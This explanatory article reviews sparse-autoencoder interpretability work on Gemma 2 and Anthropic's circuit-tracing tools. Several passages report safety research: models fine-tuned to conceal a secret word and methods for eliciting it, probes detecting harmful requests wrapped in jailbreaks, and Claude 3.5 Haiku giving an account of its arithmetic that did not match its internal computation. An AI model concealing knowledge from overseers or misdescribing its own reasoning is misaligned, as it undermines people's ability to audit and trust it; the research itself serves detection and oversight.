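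Because training costs so much, outsiders mostly have to accept DeepMind's choices. Someone who wants an autoencoder with 131K features at layer 15 of the 2B model, or one trained on French text, has to train it from scratch.

### How well the autoencoders copy the model

To test an autoencoder, the team ran Gemma 2 on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each, replaced the activations at one location with the autoencoder's copy, and measured how much the model's loss in predicting the next token rose, in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 10% less probability.

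DeepMind published these results mainly as curves. As expected, the fewer features an autoencoder uses per token, the more it harms the model's predictions. At a given number of features per token, larger dictionaries do less harm. Some of the clearest numbers come from outside DeepMind. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted Gemma Scope autoencoders into all three sizes of Gemma 2, then slightly adjusted the model's later layers to work better with the autoencoders' output. This removed 30% to 55% of the loss the autoencoders had added, leaving between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The largest increase before the adjustment must therefore have been between 0.24 and 0.38 nats, which means 21% to 32% less probability on the correct token.

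Replacing the residual stream with a reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing an MLP's or attention layer's output, even when the reconstruction errors were similar in relative size. Google DeepMind explains that the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so an error there affects all later layers. A single MLP adds only a small part of that total.

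The autoencoders' performance also depends on the type of text. In tests on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The team suspects that the training text was mostly English, so researchers studying how Gemma handles other languages can expect less accurate reconstructions of its activations.

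Following a computation across layers may require several autoencoders at once, and their errors compound. Chen and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with a comparable set of autoencoders. With three autoencoders in place, the loss was 3.55 nats. With five, it reached almost 10 nats, which is worse than guessing each word from its overall frequency. Researchers tracing computations this way have usually added back what each autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This keeps the model working, but the added part has no interpretation, which seriously limits the research that a set covering every layer is meant to support.

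The transcoders did worse than the team expected. At the same number of features per token, they raised the loss more than the autoencoders for the MLP's output did, the opposite of what earlier researchers had found on GPT-2 small. The team suggested several possible reasons, including differences between the two models' MLPs and an error in one group's code, but did not settle on one.

### Whether people can understand the features

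Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate features from 81 autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs, three layers, three locations and three levels of sparsity. Each rater saw one feature from every autoencoder in random order, with examples of text on which it was weakly and strongly active, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it mostly stood for one thing. The three designs received similar ratings, but with only 135 ratings per design, a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The study shows that JumpReLU's better reconstructions did not make its features much harder to interpret, but it was too small to rank the designs.

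The team also used Google's Gemini Flash model to score 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders with OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method. The average scores of the three designs differed little compared with the spread within each design. Features from an autoencoder with random weights scored much lower but still clearly above zero, so part of any score does not depend on what the autoencoder learned.

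This test was easier than it sounds because Gemini Flash predicted values for the same passages it had used to write the explanation, though it was not given the real ones. An explanation that fits those passages may fail on others, as Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL neurons.

A small group of features is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with 131K features, or fewer than 80. But 80 such features would account for at least eight of those active on an average token, which is more than a tenth of the total in an autoencoder that uses 70 features per token. Gated autoencoders have fewer of these features, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues admit that removing them from JumpReLU autoencoders might also remove JumpReLU's advantage in accuracy.

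### From base models to chat models

Most people use the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, but nearly all of Gemma Scope was trained on the base versions. The team therefore checked whether the base autoencoders still work after instruction tuning. It had the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 responses and used them to compare the base autoencoders with the ones it had trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than the others did.

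*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports measurements on the 2B model from outside the Gemma Scope team. Replacing the model's activations with a Gemma Scope autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.8631 nats on the base model and 0.8860 nats on the instruction-tuned one, a difference of less than 3%. Both increases are far larger than the gaps Chen and colleagues found on different text, so the comparison between the two models is more useful than the size of either figure.

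The base autoencoders compared less favorably on reconstruction error than on loss. They missed noticeably more of the instruction-tuned model's activations than the autoencoders trained on that model did. The team guesses that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds a few new chat features that have little effect on predicting the next token.

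Any features missing from Gemma Scope could still matter a great deal for safety research. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that autoencoders trained on chat data contained a feature for refusing requests, while autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not. DeepMind's autoencoders for the instruction-tuned model may have the same weakness, because the team trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting rather than on real conversations. The good result on loss therefore does not guarantee that Gemma Scope contains the features needed to study refusals or jailbreaks.

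### Hopes and admitted flaws

The team hoped to make Gemma 2 the best family of models for open interpretability research, which would also bring Google's models more outside attention. Nanda published a list of open problems. Some are about the model, such as how Gemma 2 2B adds numbers and what happens inside a model when it reasons step by step. Others are practical, such as detecting jailbreaks or steering models more precisely, and Nanda asked researchers to compare autoencoders with fair alternatives on these tasks. The rest concern the method, including whether the features are the concepts that the model really uses. Outside researchers took up several of these problems over the following two years.

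In its product announcement, DeepMind promised "unprecedented transparency" into how Gemma 2 makes decisions. Nanda and Lieberum worked on both the announcement and the technical report, which calls sparse autoencoders an immature technique and says researchers have no agreed way to measure how good one is. The report also says that autoencoders miss some features that larger ones find. Larger autoencoders have other problems. Because training favors using few features, an autoencoder may learn one feature for a common combination, such as a red car, instead of separate features for red and for car. A human rater would find the combined feature clear, although the model itself might treat color and object separately. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, DeepMind changed the training method partly to fix flaws like this.

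## August 2024 to 2026: what researchers found with Gemma Scope

In the two years after the release, some researchers used Gemma Scope to explore Gemma 2 and found features that clearly changed how the model answered questions. Others compared it with simpler methods for steering a model, classifying text or removing dangerous knowledge, and it usually performed worse. Nanda co-wrote several papers of both kinds, and many of them came out of the MATS programme. In March 2025 his team at Google DeepMind published a negative result and cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

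### Features for known and unknown names

A chatbot asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may say it has no information, or it may invent a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for what determines which of these Gemma 2 does. Ferrando and Obeso did the work in MATS, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind were co-authors.

The team took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B fill in facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team discarded the cases in between. It then ran the Gemma Scope autoencoder for every layer on the last token of each name and recorded which features were active. If f is the share of names of type t on which feature j is active, the feature's score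 as a marker of unknown names is

$$s_j = \min_t \left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right)$$

Taking the minimum rules out features that work for only some of the four types. For example, a feature with hypothetical gaps of 0.8 for players, 0.7 for films, 0.7 for songs and 0.1 for cities would score only 0.1. The team also dropped features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, because those can't be specific to names.

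In the 2B model, the best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and a matching feature for known names was active on the real versions. The team also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were active on these titles more often, and the features for known names less often.

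Steering showed that the features affect what the model does. The chat version of the 2B model refused some of the team's 100 questions about unknown names, and almost all of them when the team added the unknown-name feature. As a control, the team added ten random features at the same strength. Refusals fell sharply when the team changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction. Adding the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

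These autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. The features still controlled refusals in the chat model, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also found a likely explanation for how the features work. When Gemma recalls a fact, attention heads in its later layers copy information from the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-name feature made those heads attend less to the name, even when Gemma could recall facts about it.

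The steering was strong, at about twice the activation's normal size, and its effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The main control was also lenient. The team already had lists of known and unknown names, so it could have computed a direction from them without an autoencoder, and later studies used that kind of direction as a baseline. The experiment shows that the features affect the model's behavior, but not that an autoencoder was needed to find them.

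Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers in chat models. Gemma Scope has no autoencoder for the 2B chat model, so they used one that Bloom had trained for the older Gemma 2B. Its best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

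### Drawing out a secret word

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used Gemma Scope to look for information that a model has but doesn't reveal, a problem closer to safety. This was another MATS project with Rajamanoharan and Nanda as co-authors.

The team fine-tuned 20 copies of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to play a version of the game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about one secret word and refused to confirm it, even if the player guessed right. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations, which never contained the word, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

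The team then tried to recover the words from the activations at layer 32 using two methods. The first was the logit lens, which uses the model's last step to convert an activation from an earlier layer into token scores. The team averaged the resulting probabilities over a reply and ignored any word in the reply. The second method used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16K features. The team picked the features with the highest average value over the reply and looked up the word each one stood for. In the copy whose secret was "smile", feature 9936 was strongly active on many tokens of a reply that never used the word.

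| Method | Right in at least one of 10 attempts | Right over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Writing "My secret word is" into the reply, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Having Gemma 3 12B guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Gemma Scope, one guess | 35% | 12% |
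| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Gemma Scope, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Reading the internals worked much better than asking the model directly, but a second model that read only the hints did best. Cywiński and colleagues give that result little weight because a model with a hidden aim would not give hints about it. This is reasonable, though the experiment doesn't show whether an autoencoder would do any better on such a model. The researchers also note that a one-token secret suits the logit lens, which can only name single tokens, and that autoencoders might adapt better to hidden goals or abstract ideas.

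The team released its Taboo models, and others have since used them to try different methods. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests 21 of them without using a pre-trained autoencoder. Its method sorts each model's activations into regions, keeps the regions that contain activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the base model, and ranks the vocabulary by closeness to each region. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four tokens. Cywiński and colleagues scored their results differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. The comparison with the base model probably helped a great deal, but investigators don't always have a clean earlier copy of the model.

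### Steering against simpler methods

Ferrando and colleagues compared their features with random ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), by a Stanford-led team, compared Gemma Scope with the methods people ordinarily use to control a model. The paper had no DeepMind co-author, though the team thanks Nanda for advice on selecting features.

They sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features and tested two layers each of the 2B and 9B chat models. For every concept they collected 72 passages that contained it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that did not. The rival methods learned from these passages. The simplest rival, difference in means, averages the activations on each set and subtracts one from the other:

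$$\mathbf{w} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}^+) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}^-)$$

Researchers can use the direction **w** to detect a concept, by measuring how well a new activation matches **w**, or to steer the model towards the concept. They can use a Gemma Scope feature in the same two ways without any training examples, provided its label is right.

To grade steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The score is the harmonic mean:

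$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. An answer with a zero on any of the three ratings gets 0, so a method can't score well by putting so much of the concept into the text that it stops making sense.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
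| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Gemma Scope feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Gemma Scope feature, chosen with labelled passages | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Most of the deficit in detection came from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled passages to pick the feature, its AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, so the detection test was fairly easy.

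Choosing a feature that was a better detector slightly lowered the steering score. The other methods that edit activations also trailed prompting, which suggests that much of the problem comes from steering by adding a direction, however that direction was found. Difference in means had a higher average score than the autoencoder but beat it in only 59% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

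Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, followed up on that point in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled data to choose the features and write new labels for them, and report that autoencoders then came close to LoRA on AxBench. If so, how researchers choose a feature matters more than the original comparison suggested. However, LoRA itself was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' results. The new procedure also needs labelled data for each concept, and avoiding that was much of the appeal of a ready-made dictionary.

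### Probing 113 datasets

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. Probes take little compute, and safety researchers use them to detect things such as deception, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether Gemma Scope features make better probes. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and worked in MATS. Rajamanoharan was a co-author, and Nanda was the senior author.

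The researchers collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on only those features. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations.

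Comparing the best of many autoencoder probes with a single baseline would have favoured the autoencoders, so the team simulated a practitioner who tries every tool in a set on held-back data from each dataset and keeps the best one. The team measured how well the chosen tools did on fresh test data, then added autoencoder probes to the set and measured again. Autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. On at least some of those 14, the autoencoder probe must have done best on the held-back data but worse on the test data than the tool it replaced.

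The team then tested harder conditions, where it expected interpretable features to help. It cut the training examples to as few as two, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. They also did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed from the training text. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not activate on the French phrase.

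These results conflicted with a study from Anthropic, which had found a slight advantage for features on one dataset. Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still using only one token, and the share fell to 8.7% when the team let them use the whole text. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that early gains kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

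### Removing knowledge, and a wider benchmark

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove knowledge about bioweapons. Conmy belonged to DeepMind's interpretability team, and Farrell and Lau worked in MATS. They compared text on hazardous biology with text on general subjects, found the features that were active much more often on the biology text, and forced those features to a negative value whenever they became active. The model should then fail test questions on hazardous biology and still pass questions on other subjects. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as a negative result because the method was less effective than existing ways of unlearning.

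*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made this experiment one of eight standard tests for autoencoders. Lin, Tigges and Bloom of Decode Research worked on the benchmark, Nanda helped supervise it, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser for the results. The team ran the tests on Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16K to 1M features, but based its main findings on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. It trained these itself so that differences in training data or scale would not affect comparisons between designs.

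Most earlier work judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduce activations with a given number of active features. Several SAEBench tests instead measure whether each concept corresponds to one feature. One tests for feature absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S may activate on 95% of such words but miss a seemingly arbitrary remainder, because features for particular words activate instead. In another test, researchers edit feature values so that the model places Paris in Japan, and check that it still gives French as the language Parisians speak. In a third, they start with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict profession, switch off a few features, and check whether it stops relying on gender.

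How accurately an autoencoder copied activations was a poor predictor of these abilities. The Matryoshka autoencoder, a recent design that learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, copied activations slightly worse than the main alternatives but did best on five of the eight tests at the usual numbers of active features. Larger dictionaries copied activations more accurately and had features that were easier to label, but in most designs they were worse at keeping concepts separate.

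The million-feature autoencoders are therefore not automatically the best choice for Gemma Scope users. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features per token as a reasonable compromise, a range that includes the roughly 100 that Google marks as canonical. The benchmark also has weaknesses. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to be worth testing on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, and the simple baselines beat every autoencoder on several tasks.

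### DeepMind's own test

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said its main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published research notes explaining why the team was changing course. They had reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something possible that was hard before.

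The researchers chose to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. They thought autoencoders might have an advantage when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. They took harmful and harmless requests from public collections and added jailbreaks, which are tricks meant to get a model to comply. Some prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 4,046 training prompts used four jailbreaks, and the 3,850 final test prompts used two others, along with requests from different collections. The researchers ran all the prompts through the Gemma 2 9B chat model.

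An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single Gemma Scope feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they also did well on unseen prompts of the same kinds, but they did worse on the new kinds. There, the gap between them and the linear probe was small in absolute terms, but the team had expected features to have the advantage.

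The team also checked whether the suite itself was at fault. Gemma Scope's chat autoencoders had not been trained on real conversations, so the team trained new ones on chat transcripts and, separately, trained the existing ones further on such transcripts. Each approach closed roughly half the gap. The team recommends further training, which takes less compute, to anyone who needs an autoencoder for a chat model.

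Smith and colleagues say that this result would not have been enough on its own, and they also cite the work on steering, probing and unlearning, and the shortage of convincing successes elsewhere. An earlier study led by Karvonen had found features better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, but Smith and colleagues consider such cases rather niche. They decided to put less work into basic research on autoencoders and to study other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length. They also suggest that the field as a whole has put too much into autoencoders. They are equally doubtful about related methods such as transcoders, which Anthropic used two months later in its circuit-tracing tools.

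Most of the negative results came from people with a stake in the method. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, who had worked on Gemma Scope, co-wrote both the probing study and the notes. The results are easier to believe because these researchers had good reason to want a different answer, but the evidence comes from a fairly small group, with AxBench as the main exception.

### Why a simple probe can win

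A linear probe can use any direction in activation space, and it learns which one from labelled examples. An autoencoder probe can only combine directions already in the dictionary. If harmful intent lies along (1, 0), between the two directions from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), then the amount of harmful intent in an activation is its first number.

| Activation | True amount | First feature | Second feature | Estimate from both features |
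|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.68 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.12 |

The second feature would have the value 0.4 on the first activation, but a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 sets it to zero. A probe that uses only the second feature ranks the two activations in the wrong order. A probe that uses both features, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, ranks them correctly but gets the amounts slightly wrong. A linear probe recovers both amounts exactly. The results for harmful intent are similar, with one feature doing badly and several features doing nearly well enough.

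The example also shows that information was lost in the autoencoder's copy of the activations. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on this copy, which gave the probe every feature at once. On the training prompts, its AUROC was about 0.001 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations. On the new kinds of prompt, it was 0.048 lower.

Smith and colleagues had expected that restricting a probe to a few features would help it generalize. A probe with thousands of free weights can pick up accidental patterns that fail on new data, such as a difference in punctuation between the two classes. A probe limited to a few clear concepts should have less room for that. In hindsight they saw several ways this reasoning could fail. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If it is, the dictionary may lack some of them or have learned them badly. An accidental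 pattern can also have its own feature, which a sparse probe can pick as easily as the real signal. They now doubt that even an ideal autoencoder would necessarily produce the better probe.

### The case for looking without labels

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. *Position* (2025), which argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, bases its defence on this point. Probing and steering require someone to name the concept first, but in other tasks the goal is to find it. An auditor might want to know which concepts bias a model's decisions, and a medical researcher might want to know what in a patient's notes predicts an illness. Neither can train a probe, because they don't yet know what to label. According to the paper, the negative results all concern known concepts, and the recent successes mostly concern unknown ones.

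The DeepMind notes give some support to this. While reviewing the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one that activated on question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison understates what the autoencoders contributed.

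Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing was mostly active on full stops, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end with one. Another feature, active on ungrammatical sentences, often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and a check by three language models suggested that a quarter of those labels were wrong. In both cases, the team later got the same insight from an ordinary probe by looking at the text on which it was most active. The autoencoder was still more convenient, since Neuronpedia already had labels and examples for its features. It also splits a result into many separate features, while a probe gives one.

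The case for using autoencoders for discovery depends on how much time they save and whether they find things other methods would miss. Both are much harder to measure than classification accuracy. The Taboo experiment came close to a fair test because the investigator didn't know the secret. The autoencoder tied with the logit lens on one guess and did worse on five. Ferrando and colleagues found something interesting, but they began by sorting names into known and unknown, so their search wasn't really blind.

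### The suite or the method

Some of the failures may be due more to Gemma Scope than to autoencoders in general. The training text was probably mostly English, which could explain why a "living room" feature doesn't respond to French. Neuronpedia's labels lowered the detection scores in AxBench, and further training on chat transcripts closed half the gap in DeepMind's test. The Matryoshka design, which does well on SAEBench, became public only after Gemma Scope's release. DeepMind released a second suite in December 2025, after scaling back its research on autoencoders.

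Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in the method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 on their probing tasks and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. They also got broadly the same result on Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders from a different group. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check what the autoencoders found against the true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart, but no other study here could make this check, because nobody knows what features a language model really has.

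Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so they did not want to dismiss the method. They think future work should focus less on making reconstructions more accurate and more on finding the causes of particular failures such as absorption. They still expect autoencoders to help explain strange model behavior when there is no obvious concept to start from.

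## May 2025: Anthropic releases its circuit-tracing tools

In March 2025, the month Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, Anthropic published two papers on how features at one layer of a model lead to features at later layers and finally to the next word. An autoencoder lists only the concepts present in an activation at one layer. Anthropic's researchers traced the connections between layers with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, when a model produced a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. On May 29, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library that draws these graphs for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia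 made it available in a browser.

### Findings in a closed model

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The team then added features for another word at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

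When Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92 and another determined that it ends in 5. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. Asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not what the graph showed. The team also found that features for known names switch off "can't answer" features, a mechanism similar to one Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2.

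The team chose all of these examples from its successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing.

Anthropic published interactive versions of these graphs, the pruning method, the code for its graph viewer and advice on training the components. It did not publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders could not draw graphs for their own prompts or repeat an intervention. To apply the method to an open model, they would have had to write the tracing program themselves.

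### Replacing the MLP layers

An autoencoder can show that a Texas feature is active after a layer, but not how the MLP produced it. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. If the prediction is good, the transcoder can replace the layer, and researchers can trace the computation through its features instead of through neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, had already traced circuits this way. Their algorithm extended paths one step at a time and kept only those with the largest effects. Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their own graphs is essentially the same.

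Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^{\ell'}$$

Here **x** is the residual stream going into the MLP at layer ℓ, **f** holds the values of that layer's features, and **ŷ** is the predicted output of the MLP. An ordinary per-layer transcoder has only the last term of the sum, where ℓ' equals ℓ. Training minimizes the total squared error of all the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature's value grows, so it works much like the L0 penalty in Gemma Scope.

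Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to many layers, which shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced the chain to features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. If the model itself works that way, the CLT graph misrepresents it by leaving this out.

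CLTs also have far more parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours (nearly nine days) to train on one Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours (160 days).

Researchers can replace every MLP with the transcoder's prediction and keep the original attention heads, which produces what Anthropic calls a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a substitute that differs from the original on half of the harder tokens is a poor basis for claims about the original. Haiku's transcoder, with 30 million features,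 had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

### Making the model linear for one prompt

To close that gap, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its computations. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a fixed quantity, called an error node. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

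They also freeze the attention pattern and the normalization divisor at the values recorded for this prompt. The attention pattern is the set of weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens, and the head copies information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. The pattern and the divisor normally depend on the activations, but freezing them turns the copying and the dividing into multiplications by fixed numbers.

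What remains between one feature and the next is linear, so researchers can split a feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier features, error nodes and the tokens of the prompt. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t, drawn as an edge in the graph, is

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s \, w_{s\to t}$$

where f_s is the source's value and w measures how much of what it writes reaches the target, along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A target's incoming edges add up to its input before the JumpReLU threshold.

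Suppose a feature for "say Austin" has a threshold of 1 and these invented inputs:

| Source | Value | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital city | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Dallas | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error node | fixed | fixed | 0.5 |

The edges sum to 4, so the feature has an activation of 4, and half of its input comes from the Texas feature. If a researcher sets the Texas feature to zero, the sum falls to 2 and the feature stays active. The remaining 0.5 comes from an error node, which represents what the transcoder failed to capture. Error nodes have no inputs, so the trace stops there.

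Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, which means that the graph needs pruning. The researchers turn each node's incoming edges into shares that sum to 1, ignoring their signs. If **A** is the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the next covers paths of two steps, and so on. If the output token Austin gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 10% directly from Texas, and "say Austin" gets half of its input from Texas, then the influence of Texas is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth. In one graph, for an invented acronym, 55 nodes remained.

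A person then reads the texts on which each remaining feature is active, labels the feature, and groups features that play the same role into a supernode. In a prompt about the invented National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered every case. The simple diagrams in Anthropic's papers therefore depend on the researchers' judgment about what to group and what to leave out.

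### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph for Haiku contained both a two-step path and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

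In *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the library, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. Their annotated graph on Neuronpedia has groups of features for "capital", "state", "Texas" and "say a capital city". The Texas group contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all active on the token "Dallas". The model therefore represents Texas at that token, and attention heads carry the information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

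To test this, they drew a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value, in layers 16 to 21. The probabilities in the published chart, which is for the slightly different wording "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", changed as follows:

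| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in the top five | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |

Neuronpedia added the same kind of test to its website in August 2025. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) again uses the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B, but its interventions target one step at a time.

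| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
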